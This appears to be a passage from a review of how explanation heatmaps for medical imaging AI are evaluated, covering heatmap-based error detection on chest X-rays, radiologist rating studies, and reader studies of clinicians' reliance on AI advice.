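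The reversal also occurred with methods other than Grad-CAM. Chapagai and colleagues repeated the analysis on up to 500 X-rays per site with LIME, which hides combinations of image regions and fits a simple model to the effects, and SHAP, which divides the prediction into contributions from individual inputs. For the DenseNet, LIME's AUROC rose from 0.496 at the training hospital to 0.600 in Hanoi, and SHAP's rose from 0.454 to 0.556.

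"Reversed" may still overstate the relation. At the training hospital, the heat score alone was barely distinguishable from chance, and much of the change in Hanoi probably came from the mix of findings. Enlarged hearts made up about 15% of the DenseNet's positive calls in Hanoi but only 3% at the training hospital, and they had the most concentrated heat at both. Infiltration (a hazy shadow in the lung) had much more diffuse heat. The DenseNet reported it on 195 Hanoi X-rays, but only 58 X-rays there had it, so at least 137 of those calls were wrong. If most of the enlarged-heart calls were correct, concentrated heat would predict correctness in the pooled data without helping anyone tell a real infiltration from a false one.

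The results for individual findings support this explanation. The DenseNet's heat score beat chance in only 3 of the 20 combinations of finding and site that had enough calls to analyse, and the transformer's in none of 23. The margin beat chance in 14 of the combinations for the DenseNet and 18 for the transformer.

Labels from the new hospital did not make the heat score useful. When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the DenseNet's detector on Hanoi data, the heat score's weight became positive, as expected, but the gain in AUROC was 0.009, with an interval that included zero. They conclude that a hospital would do better to use its labelled cases to reset thresholds and confidence scores.

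The DenseNet's heatmap is also not an independent check on the prediction, since it only shows where in the image the evidence behind the class score lies. That location could still have been informative, since for positive calls the heat score was almost uncorrelated with the margin. But a confident false alarm comes from something the network scores as disease, and this is usually in the chest, as real disease is.

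### Missed findings

When the DenseNet called a finding absent, its heat was more concentrated on the chest if it had missed the finding than if the finding was truly absent, so a well-placed heatmap was a sign of error. The AUROC was 0.351 at the training hospital, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. The Hanoi figure means that when a missed finding was paired with a truly absent one, the missed finding had the more concentrated heat about 78% of the time.

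Chapagai and colleagues interpret these cases as near misses, in which the network found evidence of disease but not enough to cross the threshold. The margin also reflects this, and it detected the DenseNet's misses with an AUROC of 0.697 to 0.842. Refitting the detector on local labels produced some gains here: 0.030 for the DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and 0.024 for the DenseNet in Hanoi. This is the study's best evidence that heatmaps contain extra information about errors, though the analysis was exploratory. It also conflicts with the intuition that heat in the right place is reassuring.

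### Heat in the chest or heat on the disease

The study's main limitation is that it counts heat anywhere in the chest as well placed, even if the heatmap highlights the left lung when the nodule is in the right one. Fewer than 3% of the DenseNet's positive calls had heat less concentrated on the chest than an even spread would be, so the study provides little evidence about the rare heatmap that highlights a marker in the corner. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays* (2025) uses a similar measure, the share of heat inside a fixed lung region, because its images have no detailed annotations.

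Chapagai and colleagues had a good reason for their choice, since hospitals have no annotation when they use the software on a new patient. Using an overlap score to detect errors would also be circular, because anyone who could draw the annotation could already tell whether the software was wrong.

In some false alarms, the patient has a different disease from the one the network reported, so the heatmap can still be compared with a radiologist's annotation. *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* (Zain, Mahamud and colleagues, 2026) used Integrated Gradients to examine such cases in VinDr-CXR. The heatmaps had significantly more heat inside the radiologists' boxes than expected by chance, so they highlighted real abnormalities that the network had misidentified. A doctor who checked only whether the heat was on something abnormal would have been reassured by these heatmaps,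 even though the network's findings were wrong.

Heat on the exact lesion might still be a better guide than heat in the chest. Saporta and colleagues found that overlap rises with the model's confidence. In the polyp study, Grad-CAM's peak likewise missed the polyp less often in images with high scores (50.6%) than in all 1,000 images (76.4%). But if placement improves with confidence, a misplaced heatmap partly repeats what the probability already shows. To measure what the heatmap adds, researchers would have to compare its placement in correct and wrong calls made with equal confidence.

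They could do this without annotating each new patient by comparing the heatmap with a map of where each disease usually occurs. A pneumothorax prediction with its heat over the heart would then score low, though a false alarm in a typical location would still pass. Radiologists know far more than typical locations and can recognise, for instance, that the heat is on an old scar. Chapagai and colleagues did not test how radiologists would use the heatmaps.

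## Asking radiologists to judge the explanation

A radiologist can recognise things in a heatmap that no map of typical locations includes, so an obvious test is to show radiologists heatmaps and ask what they think, but for a long time few researchers did this. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022) reviewed 102 papers that proposed or applied explanation methods for medical images. Of these, 35% evaluated the explanations with computed metrics only, 8% with a physician study only and 5% with both, while more than half used neither.

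Studies with clinicians have since become more common, though most are small. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which clinicians rated or used explanations, 23 of them from 2025. The median study had 10 clinicians. The reviewers rated 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because they gave that rating to every study with fewer than 10 clinicians.

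### How an opinion study works

Researchers run the model on a set of images and show clinicians each image with its heatmap. The clinicians all answer the same questions about each one.

The result can depend largely on which cases radiologists are shown. In *Fusion-Based Brain Tumor Classification Using Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (Filvantorkaman, Piri and colleagues, 2025), radiologists rated heatmaps for five hand-picked brain scans. High ratings on hand-picked cases are weak evidence of how good the heatmaps a hospital would usually get are. A random sample is better, but a small one may contain no wrong predictions if the model is accurate.

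Each point on a rating scale also needs a definition, since one radiologist's 4 may be another's 3. *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) defines every point on its five-point scale. A 3, for example, means the heat partly matches the relevant regions but also covers substantial irrelevant areas. A simpler option is a yes/no question, such as whether the heat is on the right slice of a scan.

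Blinding means hiding information that could sway the rater, such as the reference annotation, the correct diagnosis or the name of the heatmap method. It can't be complete, because the rater has to know which finding the heatmap is meant to explain. It can also fail when heatmaps from different methods look different. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues, 2025), a radiologist rated heatmaps from two models without being told which model produced each one. One model's heat was often spread over many slices and the other's was concentrated on a few, so the radiologist could probably tell them apart after a while.

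Finally, researchers measure how well the raters agree, often with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between raters about the same heatmap, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when the raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. The two radiologists in the chest X-ray study had similar mean ratings, 3.27 and 3.22, but this doesn't show that they agreed, because they could have preferred different heatmaps.

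### Four questions that sound alike

| Question | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the heatmap match your judgement? | Plausibility | Whether the model relied on that region |
| Is the explanation clear? | Whether clinicians feel they understand it | Whether they understand it correctly |
| Do you trust the model? | Attitude to the model | Whether the model deserves it |
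| Would it help you? | Expected usefulness | Whether decisions improve |

Papers often treat a good answer to any of these questions as evidence that the explanation works. Filvantorkaman and colleagues report average scores of 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.0 for how well the heatmap covered the expected region, and no radiologist scored coverage higher than usefulness. But to rate usefulness, the radiologists were asked how much the explanation helped in understanding the prediction, which is a question about clarity. They also saw written rules about the tumour's size and position alongside some heatmaps, which may have raised the score. The paper gives the number of radiologists as three in one place and five in another, and reports no measure of agreement between them.

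Clinicians can also find an explanation clear without understanding it. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study in which ophthalmologists often misjudged how well they understood six kinds of output. A clinician could sincerely call a heatmap very clear while believing that it outlines the disease, when it only shows where the evidence for a score lies.

### Sixteen heatmap methods and six neurosurgeons

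Jin and colleagues compared 16 heatmap methods using both doctors' ratings and computed scores. Their network classified gliomas, a type of brain tumour, as lower or higher grade with about 88% accuracy. It used four MRI sequences, which are scans of the same brain taken with different settings to bring out different tissue. The two most relevant here are T1C, taken after an injection of contrast agent, and FLAIR, which suppresses signal from fluid.

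The raters were five neurosurgical residents and one fellow. They first learned how accurate the network was. For each method, they saw heatmaps for one MRI that the network had graded correctly and one that it had graded wrongly. They rated how closely the highlighted areas matched their clinical judgement. The survey took an hour, and two of the six also gave interviews.

The doctors' comments were more specific than their ratings. One estimated spending 90% of the reading time on T1C. A comment on one heatmap praised how well it located the tumour on FLAIR, but gave it only 75 out of 100 because it should have prioritised T1C. Jin and colleagues concluded that a heatmap should emphasise the important sequences and, within each sequence, highlight the tumour. They turned this into a metric called modality-specific feature importance (MSFI):

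$$\mathrm{MSFI}=\frac{\sum_m\varphi_m\,s_m}{\sum_m\varphi_m},\qquad s_m=\frac{\sum_{i\in L_m}S_m^i}{\sum_i S_m^i}$$

Here $S_m^i$ is the heat at position $i$ in sequence $m$, and $L_m$ is the annotated tumour. The fraction $s_m$ is therefore the mass share for one sequence, and MSFI is a weighted average of the four. The weight $\varphi_m$ is a Shapley value, a way of dividing credit among contributors:

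$$\varphi_m=\sum_{c\subseteq\mathcal M\setminus\{m\}}\frac{|c|!\,(M-|c|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(c\cup\{m\})-v(c)\big]$$

$\mathcal M$ is the set of sequences, $M$ is the number of sequences, and $v(c)$ is the network's accuracy when the tumour is visible only in the sequences in $c$. The formula averages how much accuracy improves when the tumour is also made visible in sequence $m$.

Suppose T1C has a weight of 0.8, FLAIR has 0.2 and the other sequences have 0. A heatmap with 30% of its T1C heat and 90% of its FLAIR heat on the tumour has an MSFI of $0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.9=0.42$. Swapping the two percentages raises the MSFI to 0.78.

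This metric doesn't quite measure what the doctors asked for. The weights reflect which sequences the network relies on, so if it relied mostly on FLAIR, accurate heat there would raise the score most, even though the doctors wanted T1C. The formula also divides each sequence's heat by that sequence's own total, so making all the FLAIR heat ten times stronger would leave the score unchanged. The score therefore can't show whether a heatmap emphasises the wrong sequence, which was the complaint that inspired the metric. Jin and colleagues have a separate score for this, which checks whether the sequences with the most heat are those with the largest weights.

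The doctors' average ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with both MSFI and the ordinary mass share, and 0.26 with IoU. Weighting the sequences therefore brought the score no closer to the doctors' ratings. MSFI and the mass share were almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.96.

The doctors also disagreed with each other, with an alpha of only 0.16. If $\alpha$ is the agreement between single raters, the averages from two separate panels of $n$ raters should correlate at roughly

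$$r_n=\frac{n\alpha}{1+(n-1)\alpha}$$

For six raters, this gives 0.53. A second panel of six similar doctors might therefore have matched the first only slightly better than MSFI did, so MSFI's correlation of 0.43 is less disappointing than it looks.

Jin and colleagues also asked whether doctors' ratings of a heatmap could separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. The doctors had rated far too few cases to test this, so the researchers used MSFI instead. For 12 of the 16 methods, MSFI differed significantly between correct and incorrect predictions, but the two groups overlapped so much that a doctor would probably not notice the difference. This agrees with what Chapagai and colleagues found on chest X-rays, but it is only indirect evidence about doctors, because MSFI was only moderately related to their ratings.

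The doctors tended to assume that a heatmap accurately showed the network's reasoning, and they accepted or rejected the prediction according to how plausible the heatmap looked. That would be reasonable only if the heatmaps were faithful and a plausible heatmap were a good sign of a correct prediction. Jin and colleagues found little support for either condition.

### Where ratings and overlap scores part

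The chest X-ray study used many more heatmaps than Jin and colleagues did, but only two raters. Its model produced a heatmap for a short phrase naming a finding and its location, and didn't make a diagnosis. The two radiologists rated 400 of these heatmaps, 50 for each of eight findings, without seeing the reference boxes. Their ratings correlated with IoU at 0.46 and 0.43, and with the contrast-to-noise ratio at 0.60 and 0.54. The contrast-to-noise ratio compares the heat inside the box with the heat outside it and needs no threshold.

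In both studies, a score computed directly from the heatmap's values matched the doctors' ratings more closely than IoU did. This makes sense because doctors see the heatmap's colours, not the region that a threshold would select.

Overlap scores agreed better with the radiologists' ratings when comparing two heatmaps of the same image. The radiologists also rated heatmaps from a second model, and the difference between the two ratings correlated at 0.67 with the difference in IoU. Comparing heatmaps of the same image presumably removes much of the variation between easy and hard findings. However, the radiologists were rating how much of the heat was on relevant regions, which is nearly what an overlap score measures. Ratings of trust or usefulness would probably have correlated less strongly.

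Doctors' ratings of individual methods can differ widely from the methods' computed scores. In the glioma study, DeepLIFT and a simpler method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient had the same average IoU, 0.08, and similar MSFI scores of 0.54 and 0.51. But on a scale from 0 to 1, the doctors rated DeepLIFT 0.6 and the simpler method 0.1. They rated SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image, highest, at 0.7, although its MSFI score was only 0.27.

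SmoothGrad did even worse on synthetic tumours, with an MSFI of 0.03, the second lowest of the 16 methods. Jin and colleagues designed these images so that the tumour's shape in T1C always revealed the grade, and confirmed that the trained network depended on T1C alone. The synthetic test used a different network, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that choosing a method by its ratings is risky.

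The wording of the question can matter as much as the heatmap. Müller-Franzes and colleagues compared Grad-CAM heatmaps from a standard 3D network with attention heatmaps from their own model. A radiologist with five years of experience judged 50 heatmaps per model for each of three kinds of scan, answering two yes/no questions:

| Scan | Right slice: attention | Right slice: Grad-CAM | Core of lesion: attention | Core of lesion: Grad-CAM |
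|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 40 | 23 | 26 | 0 |
| Chest CT | 49 | 14 | 28 | 0 |
| Knee MRI | 47 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total of 150 | 136 | 37 | 57 | 0 |

On the knee scans, the attention heatmaps highlighted the right slice 94% of the time but the core of the torn cartilage only 6% of the time, so the reported success rate would depend on which was measured. Both figures are informative, because finding the right slice could save time in a long scan even if the heatmap highlights the wrong place on that slice. An overlap score would barely reflect this benefit.

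Müller-Franzes and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single rater made the results subjective, and that they had no outlines precise enough to compute IoU. The comparison also changed both the network and the heatmap method, so it doesn't show which caused the improvement.

### An accurate model that radiologists distrusted

In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) trained a network that recognises a group of inherited muscle diseases on MRI with about 95% accuracy. Seven radiologists, with one to nine years of experience, outlined the disease on five images and gave their opinions of the network's heatmaps for those images. The researchers deliberately included heatmaps with high and low overlap scores.

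None of the seven radiologists agreed that the heatmaps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two leaned toward distrust.

The problem may lie more with the heatmaps than with the model. In a deletion test, Abbaspour Onari and colleagues blurred each image in steps, starting with either the hottest or the coolest areas of its heatmap. On average, the order made almost no difference to the prediction (0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1). The heatmaps therefore seem to have shown very little about what the predictions depended on, and they may be why the radiologists distrusted the model. The model could still have been using a shortcut, but these heatmaps are poor evidence for or against that.

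The results for single heatmaps were just as hard to interpret. The fifth heatmap had 80% of its heat inside a senior radiologist's reference outline, but the share inside the seven raters' own outlines ranged from 0% to 84%. In their comments, raters both praised this heatmap for distinguishing healthy from diseased muscle and criticised it as unspecific and incomplete. The fourth heatmap had only 6% of its heat inside the reference outline, yet it also received a favourable comment.

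Some radiologists seem to have thought the warm colours marked healthy tissue. One complained that a heatmap covered "only some of the healthy tissues", although the reference outlines marked disease. If raters disagree about what the colours mean, their ratings can't be compared.

### Ratings from people who know the answer

A radiologist who has already spotted a large effusion will tend to approve of a heatmap that covers it. The rating then confirms the radiologist's own reading and doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer, which is also true of an overlap score. Telling raters the diagnosis makes this worse, because they no longer have to find the disease before judging whether the heatmap covers it.

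*Cross-modal triage network* (Ghulam, Mittal and Ukwatta, 2026) illustrates what such ratings can miss. Its network sorts chest X-rays by urgency, using the image and the referring doctor's written reason for the examination. One radiologist graded 116 of the network's heatmaps from 1 (heat on unrelated anatomy or hardware) to 5 (heat centred precisely on the disease) and found 54.3% of them acceptable.

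However, the heatmaps cover only the image. On the validation data, a version of the network that used only the text agreed with the reference labels almost as well as the full network (0.908 compared with 0.909, where 1 is perfect agreement). A version that used only the image scored 0.395. The urgency ratings therefore seem to have come mostly from the text, which a heatmap of the X-ray cannot show. A radiologist could correctly give a heatmap a 5 and still learn almost nothing about why the network called the case urgent.

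### Preference and benefit

Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, asked 47 neurosurgeons about software that outlines important structures during pituitary surgery through the nose. The surgeons saw the same still image with five kinds of explanation, in random order:

- a map of how certain the software was at each point
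- a certainty percentage for each structure
- a score for how closely the scene resembled the training images
- the two most similar training images
- a heatmap of the regions that mattered most to the software

They answered five questions about each, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows three of the questions and the average of all five.

| Explanation | I understand how the AI works | Shows how accurate the AI is | Useful for my goals | Average of all five |
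|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | 4.00 | 4.32 | 3.96 | 4.18 |
| Certainty score | 3.85 | 4.38 | 3.85 | 4.08 |
| Similarity score | 3.70 | 4.11 | 3.70 | 3.80 |
| Similar images | 3.83 | 3.64 | 3.49 | 3.68 |
| Heatmap | 3.62 | 3.53 | 3.38 | 3.62 |

The heatmap had the lowest average, and the surgeons didn't rank it significantly above the outlines with no explanation. The similar images did nearly as well as the certainty score on understanding but much worse on usefulness, so the surgeons made some distinction between the questions. Still, their answers to the five questions were closely related. Khan and colleagues take this as support for averaging the answers, but it could also mean that many surgeons formed one general impression and applied it to every question.

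All the explanations were mock-ups. The researchers drew the coloured overlays in graphics software and made up plausible numbers. This was a sensible way to compare ideas before building anything, but the certainty score got 4.38 for showing how accurate the software was, even though its percentages were invented. Surgeons clearly want to know how certain the software is. The mock-ups can't show whether real certainty scores would help them, and a high score on a wrong answer could do harm.

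In the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, results were most favourable for expected usefulness, with 20 of 22 studies positive. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for instance by checking whether clinicians accepted deliberately wrong predictions, and two of those six found a benefit.

### What clinicians notice

Despite these problems, asking doctors is still useful, because a computed score can only detect failures that someone thought of in advance. The doctors in the glioma study noticed that a heatmap could locate the tumour well and still emphasise the wrong scan. IoU and the hit rate would not have revealed this, and even the metric designed in response doesn't fully capture it.

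Clinicians can also explain why a heatmap has a low overlap score. If it highlights a pacemaker lead, for example, a radiologist can identify the lead. Developers can then edit the lead out of the image and see whether the prediction changes, much as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers on COVID-19 X-rays.

Other complaints are about the display. Ghulam and colleagues had the radiologist re-evaluate 12 heatmaps in higher-contrast colours after feedback that the originals were hard to read. Overlap scores don't depend on the colour scheme. One of the surgeons in the pituitary study objected that the heatmap emphasised obvious structures more than the transitional areas between them, where operating is most dangerous. That heatmap was only a drawing, but the comment is still useful for designing real ones.

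Comments like these don't depend on agreement between raters the way average ratings do. If one radiologist notices that the heatmap's highlighted area follows a pacemaker lead, anyone can check the image.

### Designing a better study

Most of these problems have at least a partial remedy, and several cost very little:

- Sample cases at random from correct detections, false alarms and missed findings, and report each group separately. Otherwise, a few wrong predictions will disappear into the average.
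- Have raters record their own diagnosis, and mark where they see it, before they see the heatmap or the model's answer. Researchers can then check whether raters simply prefer heatmaps that agree with them.
- Mix in some fake heatmaps, such as one from another patient with the same finding or one painted over the disease by hand. If the fakes get equally good ratings, the ratings reflect location and not the model's reasoning.
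- Explain what the colours mean, then test it with a question that has a right answer, such as what would happen to the prediction if the warm area were hidden.
- Ask about location, clarity, trust and expected usefulness separately, and define each point on the scale. A question about trust should specify whether it means the heatmap, this prediction or the model in general.
- Show heatmaps from different methods in random order, with the same colours and smoothing, so that raters don't reward a method for its presentation.
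- Use enough raters. With agreement as low as in the glioma study, the formula above gives about 21 raters before the averages from two panels would correlate at 0.8. Better training and clearer scales should reduce that number.
- Show each rater a few heatmaps twice. Someone who gives the same heatmap a 2 and later a 4 is unsure, which is a different problem from two radiologists who consistently disagree.
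- Publish every rater's scores and comments along with the averages, including for the heatmaps that nobody liked.

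## Testing whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

A radiologist who gives a heatmap the highest rating might have reached the same diagnosis without it. To measure usefulness, researchers have to compare the decisions clinicians make with and without the explanation. They do this in a reader study, in which clinicians interpret cases under different conditions and researchers check their answers against a reference diagnosis.

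### Separating the explanation from the answer

AI software usually shows an explanation together with an answer, and the answer alone can change a clinician's mind. A reader study therefore needs three conditions:

1. The clinician sees only the image.
2. The clinician sees the image and the AI's answer.
3. The clinician sees the image, the AI's answer and the explanation.

The effect of an explanation is the difference between clinicians' performance with the AI's answer alone and their performance with both the answer and the explanation. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested ten clinicians under these two conditions and with no AI help, asking them to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Their average error was 23.5 days with the image only, 15.7 days with the AI's answer and 14.3 days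 with the explanation as well. Without the answer-only condition, the full 9.2-day improvement would have looked like the effect of "explainable AI", although 7.8 days of it came from the answer.

Commercial software can make this comparison difficult. For example, Novak (2026) describes qER, a product for head CT scans that lists the abnormalities it finds and marks their locations on the relevant slices. A study that compares readers with and without such a product measures the combined effect of the list and the markings.

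The test also needs cases that the AI gets wrong. If the AI is always right, readers do best by agreeing with it, so anything that makes its answers more persuasive will look helpful. Ideally, some readers would see a case with the right answer and others would see the same case with a wrong one, because the cases an AI gets wrong may be unusually easy or hard for people.

Many studies have each reader see the same images in every condition, with a gap between sessions so that readers are less likely to remember them. The order of the conditions should vary from reader to reader, because otherwise the effect of practice can be mistaken for an effect of the explanation.

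### Measuring reliance

Besides accuracy, reader studies often measure time, confidence and reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Clinicians who rely on an AI appropriately can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

Agreeing with the AI doesn't necessarily mean relying on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if a person's first answer already matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether the advice influenced them. Researchers therefore often ask participants for an answer before showing them the AI's, though committing to an answer first may change how a clinician treats the advice.

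For numerical estimates, Nicolson and colleagues used the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards the AI:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\hat y_1-\hat y_2}{\hat y_1-\hat y_m}$$

Here $\hat y_1$ is the clinician's first estimate, $\hat y_2$ is the final one, and $\hat y_m$ is the model's. If a clinician first estimates 200 days, the model predicts 220, and the clinician settles on 210, the weight of advice is 0.5.

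Nicolson and colleagues also classified each decision as appropriate reliance, over-reliance or under-reliance. Reliance was appropriate if clinicians moved towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and ignored it otherwise. This definition avoids an arbitrary cut-off for a "correct" estimate, but it can give strange results when the truth lies between the two estimates. Suppose the true age is 196 days, the clinician first says 200 and the model's estimate is 190. The clinician's first estimate is closer than the model's, so changing it to 196 counts as over-reliance, even though the final estimate is perfect. They acknowledge that their definition doesn't assess whether the estimate improved.

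### A worked example

A simple invented example shows how an explanation can help with one AI and do harm with another. An AI answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows bleeding. Without an explanation, clinicians accept 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. With an explanation, they accept 95% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy is

$$A=q\,r+(1-q)(1-w)$$

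where $q$ is the share of the AI's answers that are right, $r$ is the share of right answers that clinicians accept, and $w$ is the share of wrong answers that they accept. Rejecting a wrong answer counts as correct because there are only two possible answers.

| AI's accuracy | Clinicians with the answer alone | Clinicians with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78% | 77% |
| 66.7% | 80% | 80% |
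| 80% | 84% | 86% |
| 90% | 87% | 90.5% |

The break-even point depends only on the two changes in acceptance:

$$q^*=\frac{\Delta w}{\Delta r+\Delta w}=\frac{0.10}{0.05+0.10}=\frac{2}{3}$$

The explanation makes clinicians worse at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, as the gap between the rates at which they accept each shrinks from 50 to 45 percentage points. If the AI is right 80% of the time, they still become more accurate, because they agree with it more often. Higher accuracy therefore does not prove that an explanation helps clinicians recognise errors.

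The relevant accuracy is the AI's accuracy on the answers clinicians actually see. Chapagai and colleagues found that 56.6% of their DenseNet's positive calls in Hanoi were false. With the acceptance rates in the example, adding an explanation to those calls would lower clinicians' accuracy from 73.0% to 69.5%. The break-even point also rises if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. If it does three times as much harm, the AI has to be right about 86% of the time for the explanation to be worth showing.

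How often clinicians follow the AI is a poor guide to how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow it two thirds of the time. They would be right in every case if they rejected exactly the wrong answers, but in only a third of cases if they followed all the wrong ones.

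Effects of this size are also hard to detect. A study with separate groups would need about 5,000 independent decisions in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 84% to 86%. If each clinician read 50 cases, that would take about 100 clinicians per group, and more in practice, because one person's decisions aren't independent. Fewer clinicians are needed if the same people read the same cases in both conditions, but a study with ten readers could still easily miss a worthwhile benefit or a dangerous side effect.

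### Correct marks on chest X-rays

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 222 physicians, some in radiology and others in internal or emergency medicine, each diagnosed eight cases. All received diagnostic advice, with or without a mark on the X-ray showing where the condition was visible. The researchers labelled the advice as coming from either an AI or an experienced radiologist.

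The analysis covered only six of the cases, because one X-ray was normal and a technical fault removed the marks from another. The marks improved the average accuracy of the non-radiologists by 5.66%, which was statistically significant. Radiologists improved by 3.41%, which was not statistically significant, although the marks seemed to help them substantially too on the hardest case.

All the advice was correct, so the study covers only half of the worked example, the rise in acceptance of right answers. The other half, how clinicians respond to wrong answers, is important because physicians in an earlier study, *Do as AI say*, often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether they thought it came from an AI or a person. Those with less expertise in the task were particularly likely to agree with whatever advice they received.

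The marks showed the correct location of the disease, and physicians saw the same kind of mark with advice labelled as human, so the study also did not test explanations of a model. The results suggest that the marks helped less when the advice was labelled as AI, though the difference was not significant. In the main regression, a mark multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.30 for advice labelled as human, and the estimates imply a figure of about 1.3 for advice labelled as AI.

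### Annotations on brain scans

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) ran a much stronger test in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. Their 125 participants from ten countries looked for bleeding on 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan three times in separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's answer, and with the answer and annotations. The order of the conditions was random.

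The trial has since appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 50 participants were expert radiologists and 75 were novices, including trainees and physicians from other specialties. The AI's answer was right for 80% of the scans.

Annotations reduced under-reliance and improved accuracy and confidence, especially on difficult scans with bleeding. This is the best evidence so far that showing a location can improve decisions. With 50 scans per participant, the trial had about 6,250 decisions in each condition, enough to detect fairly small effects.

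Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 (interval 1.49 to 2.28) compared with no AI. This estimate therefore combines the effect of the advice with that of the annotations, and it excludes cases where the AI's advice was wrong.

Gaube and colleagues conclude that under-reliance did more damage than over-reliance. This may partly reflect the mix of cases, because the AI gave each participant about 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Someone who rejected 15% of the right answers and accepted half of the wrong ones would make six errors by under-relying and five by over-relying. With a less accurate AI, over-reliance could easily cause more errors than under-reliance.

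Clinicians also under-rely on AI advice in tasks other than reading brain scans. In *Calibrating Reliance*, more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The advice raised average accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and ignoring good advice was more common than following bad advice.

The abstract of the brain-scan study calls the explanations "annotations" and doesn't identify them as heatmaps of what influenced the model. The benefit may have come from showing readers where to look, which an expert's mark or a network trained to outline bleeding could also do.

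### Explanations from the model itself

Nicolson and colleagues did use explanations that came from the model, which estimated age by comparing parts of the new ultrasound image with parts of images from its training data. Clinicians saw the matching areas as heatmaps and boxes, along with the idea that "this looks like that". The four examples shown accounted for an average of 80% of the model's reasoning.

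Adding these explanations reduced the average error by 1.4 days. A paired calculation from the ten clinicians' published results gives a 95% interval from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7 days. Ten clinicians were therefore too few to determine whether the explanations had an effect. Everyone saw the explanations last, so practice may also account for some of the improvement.

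With the explanations, error fell for six clinicians, by 7.1 days for two of them, and rose for four, by up to 4.6 days. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit. One clinician, whose error rose by 4.4 days, lost interest in the algorithm because of the explanations and stopped revealing its predictions, so poor explanations seem to have cancelled the benefit of good predictions.

Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to improve more, with a correlation of −0.74 between perceived helpfulness and the change in error. This suggests that clinicians' opinions are a better guide to whether explanations help than the evidence on ratings implies, but the result comes from only ten people.

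Clinicians' confidence rose slightly with explanations, from 3.33 to 3.39 out of 5, while their trust and reliance did not change significantly. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied its answers than they were with or without explanations. Their reluctance to defer is more surprising because they weren't used to estimating age from an image without taking measurements.

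*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested Grad-CAM heatmaps on X-rays of the arm and hand. The participants were 54 students and 40 radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. Each looked at up to three examinations, chosen at random from 21. They first judged an image without help, then saw the model's heatmap, and later its answer with a confidence percentage. The model was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. The table shows the percentage of decisions that were correct.

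| Participants and cases | No AI | After the heatmap | After the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3 | 40.8 | 57.3 |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0 | 53.3 | 49.4 |
| Students, abnormal cases | 63.3 | 50.7 | 59.9 |
| Students, normal cases | 39.9 | 41.7 | 50.0 |
| Radiographers, AI right | 50.5 | 52.6 | 65.2 |
| Radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6 | 65.5 | 64.3 |
| Radiographers, abnormal cases | 68.4 | 64.5 | 84.8 |
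| Radiographers, normal cases | 49.2 | 52.2 | 49.9 |

On abnormal cases, accuracy fell significantly after readers saw the heatmap. It fell more for students than for radiographers, and students' accuracy fell even when the model's answer was right. Perhaps a heatmap is confusing without the model's answer, because readers can't tell whether the warm area is evidence for or against a fracture.

The improvement after participants saw the AI's answer is harder to interpret. Participants judged the images one at a time before and after seeing the heatmap, but the AI's answer applied to the whole examination. A fracture may be visible from only one angle, so judging a single image can be harder than judging the whole examination. The study also had no condition with the AI's answer and no heatmap, so it can't show whether the heatmap made the answer more or less useful.

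Case difficulty also complicates the results, because the AI made its mistakes on cases that people found easier. Before any AI feedback, participants were right 62.3% of the time on the cases the AI got wrong, but only 49.2% of the time on those it got right. Viewing conditions were also poor, with 43% of participants using a mobile phone and only 3% a diagnostic workstation. These are good reasons to doubt the exact percentages, but each participant used the same screen before and after seeing the heatmap, so a poor screen alone can't explain why accuracy fell.

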